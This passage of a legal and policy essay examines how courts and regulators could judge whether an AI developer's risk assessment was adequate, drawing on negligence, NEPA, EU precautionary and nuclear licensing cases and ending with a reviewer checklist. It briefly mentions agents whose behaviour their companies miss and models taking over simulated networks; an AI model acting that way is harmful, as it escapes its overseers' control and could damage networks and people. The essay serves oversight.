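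The Commission's power to evaluate a model may matter more than its power to demand documents. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company can truthfully report only what it has noticed, but the Commission's experts could run the model and look for behaviour the company missed.

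## How courts and regulators can judge an assessment adequate

What happens after an assessment is a poor guide to whether the assessment was good enough. If a model adds billion-dollar cyberattacks at a rate of 0.01 a year, as in the earlier worked example, there is a 99% chance that it will cause none in a given year. At the pessimistic rate of 0.03, the chance is still 97%. A year without such an attack therefore gives a judge almost no help in choosing between the two estimates.

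An attack would be more informative, because it is three times as likely under the higher estimate. A judge who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should then give the higher one a probability of about 75%. But the developer could have done excellent work, honestly estimated 0.01 and been unlucky. People who know that a disaster happened also tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. The recitals of the AI Office's Code make a small allowance for this by recognising that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

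A reviewer therefore has to judge the work by what the developer knew at the time or could have found out. Checking the developer's smaller predictions helps. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, the safety margin should take account of the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", and signatories have to forecast when their models will reach higher risk tiers. If a company has wrongly predicted three times that its next model would stay below a tier, a regulator has good reason to distrust its fourth prediction.

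Judges and regulators have faced versions of this problem with barges, railways, antibiotics and nuclear reactors. To compare their methods, suppose a developer's staff write four cyber scenarios for a new model, and the fourth is the attack on the freight company. They test the first three and find nothing alarming. They have no suitable network simulation for the fourth, and building one would cost $1 million and delay the release, so they drop it. The developer's report doesn't mention the fourth scenario and concludes that the cyber risk is "low".

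### Reasonable care

Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. SB 53 imposes no such duty, but victims of a disaster could presumably still sue a developer for negligence.

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, workers in New York harbour adjusted the lines holding a row of barges, and six barges drifted away. One, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak, so the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

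Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for the attendant's absence. He found no general rule in the earlier cases and said the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the size of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is liable if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. A threatening storm or a crowded harbour raises the expected harm and so justifies more care.

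Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so it is useful to compare a precaution's cost with the harm it prevents. If 0.01 attacks are expected a year and each would cause $1 billion in harm, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and a safeguard that halves the risk is worth $5 million a year. At 0.03 attacks a year, the same safeguard is worth $15 million. If it costs $8 million a year, a developer that leaves it out is negligent on the second estimate but not on the first. The verdict therefore depends on the expected frequency of attacks, which experts dispute.

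The same reasoning applies to the test the company skipped. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the $1 million simulation would have revealed the higher risk. The company would then have added the safeguard, for a net benefit of $7 million in the first year. A 20% chance of $7 million is worth $1.4 million, which is more than the test cost, so skipping it was negligent. If the chance was only 10%, the test was worth $700,000 and the company could reasonably skip it.

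Hand put no numbers into his formula and offered the algebra only to bring the idea "into relief". He decided the case on its facts. It was wartime, the harbour was busy, and the owner should have expected that hurried workers might tie the barges badly. A court could reason about the freight scenario in the same way. The company's own staff thought the scenario serious enough to write down, and a network simulation was an established kind of test.

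In the barge case, the attendant had invented a story to explain his absence, and the court treated the story as evidence that he had no excuse. If a company recorded a false reason for dropping a test, a judge could similarly conclude that the company had no excuse.

The court also considered which losses the attendant could have prevented. He couldn't have stopped the barges from drifting, so his absence didn't reduce what the owner could recover for the collision. He could have saved the barge from sinking, so the owner had to bear a third of that loss. A developer would likewise be responsible only for harm that the missing test would have helped prevent. If the model later helped somebody make a pathogen, the missing cyber test would be irrelevant. If the freight attack happened, the company could argue that the model would have passed the test anyway. Experts could check this by running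 the test afterward, but only if the company had kept the version of the model it released.

### What other companies do

The company might answer that none of its competitors tested the freight scenario either. Hand rejected a similar defence in 1932, in an opinion excerpted at length in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, an economics course page. In March 1928, two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Both had radio receivers, but the sets belonged to the crew and didn't work. With working radios, the masters would have heard a forecast that sent other tugs into shelter.

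Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner broke no industry custom by not supplying them. Hand held the tugs liable anyway, because an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Common industry practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but a court can require more. The Code's "state of the art" standard goes beyond best practice, so it too can require more than most companies do.

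A judge should apply this rule carefully to AI. The radios were cheap, fairly reliable and obviously useful. A new test of a model may be neither cheap nor reliable, and one developer's use of it doesn't show that it works. Hand also suggested in the barge case that custom might settle whether an attendant had to stay aboard at night. But the freight company's attackers were using well-known methods, and other organisations were already testing models on simulated networks. The defence that nobody else tested this scenario would therefore be weak.

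### Damages too large to pay

Negligence law encourages care by making careless companies pay, which works badly if the damage exceeds everything the company owns. Suppose a company can pay at most $20 billion, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company expects to pay only $20 million. A safeguard costing $100 million a year that removed the risk would easily pass Hand's test, yet the company would expect to save $80 million a year by leaving it out.

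The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. But the court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, which is the same disputed number. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss. After an incident that caused $5 million of damage, a punitive award of $45 million would be near the usual limit, but far below what Weil's approach could require.

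Legislators could instead make developers buy insurance, as American reactor operators must. Insurers would want to inspect the assessment and might charge a developer more if its safeguards were weak. But they would struggle to set a price because they have no record of AI catastrophes to work from.

### Environmental review

A court can also review how the decision-maker reached the decision, without judging the size of the risk. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide Substantial Deference to Agencies* describes NEPA as "purely procedural", meaning that an agency can approve a harmful project if it has studied the harm properly.

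In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in a national forest in Washington State, the Supreme Court held that the Forest Service had to discuss how to reduce the damage but didn't need a finished plan for doing so. The Court read the National Environmental Policy Act as requiring agencies to make informed decisions, even if those decisions are unwise.

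The case also involved a dispute over catastrophic risks. Earlier regulations had required a "worst case analysis" when information was missing. The Court accepted a replacement rule that told agencies to consider catastrophic effects, even unlikely ones, if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. This was a sensible rule for rare disasters, but the White House council responsible for the regulations has since rescinded them (Crowell & Moring, *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review*, 2025).

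In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to be still more lenient. The case, summarised in SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, concerned a federal board's approval of the Uinta Basin Railway. A lower court had faulted the board for not studying projects elsewhere connected with the line. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse, though only five joined the majority opinion. Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA* reports that courts should not micromanage an agency's choices about scope and detail that fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". Commentary from Columbia Law School leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard or created a new one.

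Under this approach, the company's silence about the freight scenario would be a bigger problem than the missing test. A court could accept a paragraph explaining that the staff had no suitable simulation and therefore assumed the model could carry out the attack. The invented report gives no reason, so the court has nothing to defer to. Even if the court found the report inadequate, the model might stay available while the company redid the work. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains that a flawed review doesn't always require a court to set aside the approval in the meantime.

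Procedural review suits judges because they can spot an unexplained gap in an assessment without being experts in hacking. But a company with good paperwork can pass the review even if its decision was bad.

A court that gave an AI developer the deference shown in *Seven County* would also be letting the developer judge its own project. The majority deferred because deciding what to study involves choices that are "fact-dependent, context-specific, and policy-laden", according to Holland & Hart's *SCOTUS Reins in NEPA*. A public board with no stake in the profits made those choices. An AI developer, like the railway company in that case, stands to profit from its project, and in California no public body decides before release whether the developer's assessment is good enough.

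### Antibiotics and scientific uncertainty

European judges have more experience of reviewing decisions about risks that scientists can't yet confirm. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster, because it feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and the resistance would spread to people. Pfizer, the only producer of one of the drugs, virginiamycin, challenged the ban. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found too little evidence of a risk to justify the ban.

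The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002. As Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle*, the court held that the Council didn't have to prove the risk was real but couldn't base a ban on "mere conjecture". The authorities needed as thorough a scientific assessment as possible, based on the best available data and expert advice that was excellent, independent and transparent. They could depart from that advice if they gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The judges would not choose between competing scientific views and would intervene only if the authorities had made a manifest error.

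The court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), also states that authorities can't set the acceptable risk at zero. It distinguishes the scientific assessment from the decision about how much risk to accept, which is for the political authority to make.

If the Commission restricted the invented company's model because of the freight scenario, the company could argue, as Pfizer did, that nobody had shown the risk to be real. The Commission would need some evidence, but it wouldn't have to wait for a test of that particular model. In a companion case about bacitracin zinc, another of the antibiotics, the court let the authorities rely on what they knew about similar drugs, even though they had not asked the committee about bacitracin zinc itself. The Commission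 could likewise rely on evidence that similar models had taken over simulated networks.

The company's one-word conclusion, "low", would carry little weight because it gives no reasons. During the dispute over virginiamycin, Denmark submitted a new study on live rats, and the scientific committee replied only that the study contained no new information. The court refused to treat this reply as a scientific opinion, partly because the committee had given no reasons.

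In *Pfizer*, a company accused a public authority of being too cautious. The precautionary principle can also be used against an authority that is too lenient. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats the principle as a limit on the EU institutions' broad discretion. In 2007 the court that decided *Pfizer* annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat, partly because the assessment had not dealt with studies of a possible link to Parkinson's disease. Leaving the scenario untested is a very similar omission. If the AI Office accepted the AI company's report without asking about the freight attack, it could be making a similar mistake, although an outsider might find it hard to challenge that decision in court.

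The AI Act gives the EU's Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over fines on providers of general-purpose models, so the court can cancel, reduce or increase them. The limited review in *Pfizer* therefore doesn't extend to the size of a fine.

### Nuclear licensing

In all these cases, the court reviewed a decision that had already been made, whereas a nuclear regulator judges a reactor's safety before it operates. An American reactor can't operate without a licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may grant one only if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the plant won't endanger public health and safety. The applicant has to supply the evidence and generally has the burden of proof if opponents contest the licence at a hearing.

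Licensing would be the simplest way to deal with the freight scenario. The regulator would ask about it, and the company couldn't release the model until it had answered satisfactorily, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

Who has to prove what may matter more than the wording of the legal standard. In a negligence case, the victims have to prove their claim, so a company that never ran a test may benefit from the lack of evidence. Under a licence, the burden of proof is on the company, so missing evidence counts against it. The Code falls between the two, because a signatory has to give the AI Office its justification for the risk but can release the model without waiting for a reply.

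The drawback is that review can take years. In 2020, NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, received the commission's technical approval for its first design after waiting more than three years. AI developers release new models every few months. An AI regulator would also lack a nuclear regulator's decades of operating records when deciding what counts as reasonable assurance.

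### Precise rules or broad standards

Legislators could spare judges some of this work by writing exact rules, such as a speed limit, instead of broad standards, such as "drive with reasonable care." A rule for AI might require at least 60 runs on a named cyber range. The developer would know what to do, and an official with no technical training could check whether it had complied.

However, that rule could soon become outdated, as AISI's hardest range did. Developers could also train their models on similar networks, or learn which abilities the range doesn't measure. In the invented case, if the named range simulated a power station, a company could follow the rule and never consider the freight attack.

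A standard such as "state of the art" is less likely to become outdated. The Code's recitals even allow for a company that achieves equal or better safety by a more efficient method. But such a standard leaves developers unsure what will count as adequate, and the AI Office needs experts as good as the developers' own to judge the methods they choose.

The AI Office may not have enough staff. In their 2025 statement, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs asked for 100 staff in the office's safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. They praised the existing staff but wrote that urgent deadlines kept the team so busy that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. They pointed to AISI, which had hired from the leading developers by offering unusually high government salaries and recruiting in person in California.

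The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take a lot of work to write but little to apply, so they suit situations that arise often. Frontier releases are rare and differ considerably from one another, which favours standards. There is a case for at least a few rules, because a mistake could be very harmful and a regulator with few experts can enforce a rule more easily than a standard.

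### Four ways to make the duty clearer

Regulators could keep the broad standard and publish a minimum that rises over time. For example, the AI Office could expect every cyber assessment in 2027 to include a simulated network with active defenders, then replace that test once most models passed it. Developers would know what to do for a year, and the law wouldn't depend on an obsolete test. But companies might treat the minimum as all they had to do. The regulator would also have to notice when a test had stopped being useful, a job the chairs said nobody had.

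A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability or penalties if it takes specified steps. SB 53 already has a small one for incident reporting. In AGORA's text of the law, the Office of Emergency Services can approve a federal law or guidance document whose requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A company that chooses to follow the federal requirements then counts as complying with the state's reporting rules to that extent. If it fails to meet them, it also violates SB 53. The office must withdraw its approval if the federal requirements no longer meet that standard of equivalence.

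A safe harbour for assessments would give developers a strong reason to pay for good tests, because the tests would protect them in court. But it would be dangerous if it protected a company that knew about a risk the specified steps didn't cover. The invented company had written down the freight scenario, and it shouldn't escape liability just because the scenario wasn't on an official list. A sensible safe harbour would expire after a fixed period and exclude any serious risk the company had identified but not examined.

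*Technical standards bodies*, rather than legislators, could write the detailed methods. They can bring together engineers, security specialists and academics, and revise a testing method without a vote in parliament. But large companies can send the most people to the meetings, and agreement takes time. European bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for the standards supporting the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. A standard can also focus on whether a company has documented procedures, which is easier to agree on than how much danger is acceptable.

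*Licensing* is easiest to justify where a mistake would be irreversible, because it is the only one of these proposals that requires a developer to convince someone else before going ahead. It would also do the most harm if the regulator were slow or wrong. A long review could keep useful security tools from defenders, and an expensive one could protect the largest developers from competition. To prevent an incident like the Hugging Face attack, the regulator would also have to license training or internal use, and so approve far more decisions.

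A rising minimum with a narrow safe harbour looks like the best of these options for now. It would give developers some certainty, and a regulator could run it with fewer experts than licensing would need. The case for licensing would be much stronger if regulators could review a model in weeks.

### A checklist for reviewers

The Code and SB 53 already contain most of the questions a reviewer needs to ask. In the table below, "Measure" and "Appendix" refer to the Code, and section numbers refer to SB 53. A company subject only to Californian law doesn't break that law by failing one of the Code's items, unless its own framework promises the same thing. A reviewer in California can still use the Code's items to examine whether a company's claims were reasonable.

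| Question | Legal text | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company write scenarios for each risk and explain any it dropped? | Measures 2.1, 2.2 and 7.3 | Internal notes contain a scenario that the report leaves out |
| Is there a test, or other evidence, for each important step? | Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3; section 22757.12(a)(2) | The company tested only what it already had tests for |
| Does the company explain how a test result could lead to harm? | Measure 3.3 | The report gives scores without attackers, targets or barriers |
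| Does the risk estimate have a range and a source for each part? | Measure 3.4 | A single word or number without reasons |
| Did the company choose its limit and safety margin before it saw the results? | Measure 4.1; section 22757.12(a)(2) | It moved a risk tier shortly before release |
| Does the report compare the risk with and without safeguards? | Measure 7.3; section 22757.12(a)(3) and (4) | Only the lower figure appears |
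| Does the company state what would change its decision? | Measure 7.2 | No conditions, or conditions that nobody monitors |
| Did it assess the model before using it internally? | Measure 4.2; section 22757.12(a)(10) | The first serious assessment came just before release |
| Did qualified outsiders test the model? | Measure 7.4 and Appendix 3.5; section 22757.12(a)(5) | No evaluator took part and the company gives no reason |
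| Has the company looked for mistakes since release? | Measure 3.5 | It has collected no new evidence about how people use the model |
| Do its public claims match its evidence? | Section 22757.12(e) | A confident claim rests on a narrow test |

A reviewer should weigh how serious each failure is rather than count the failures. A missing source for one estimate may be easy to correct, while one untested scenario could undermine the whole conclusion. The invented company would fail the first two checks because it dropped the freight scenario without a reason or a substitute for the test. It could also fail the last check because it called the cyber risk "low" with no evidence about one of its own four scenarios.
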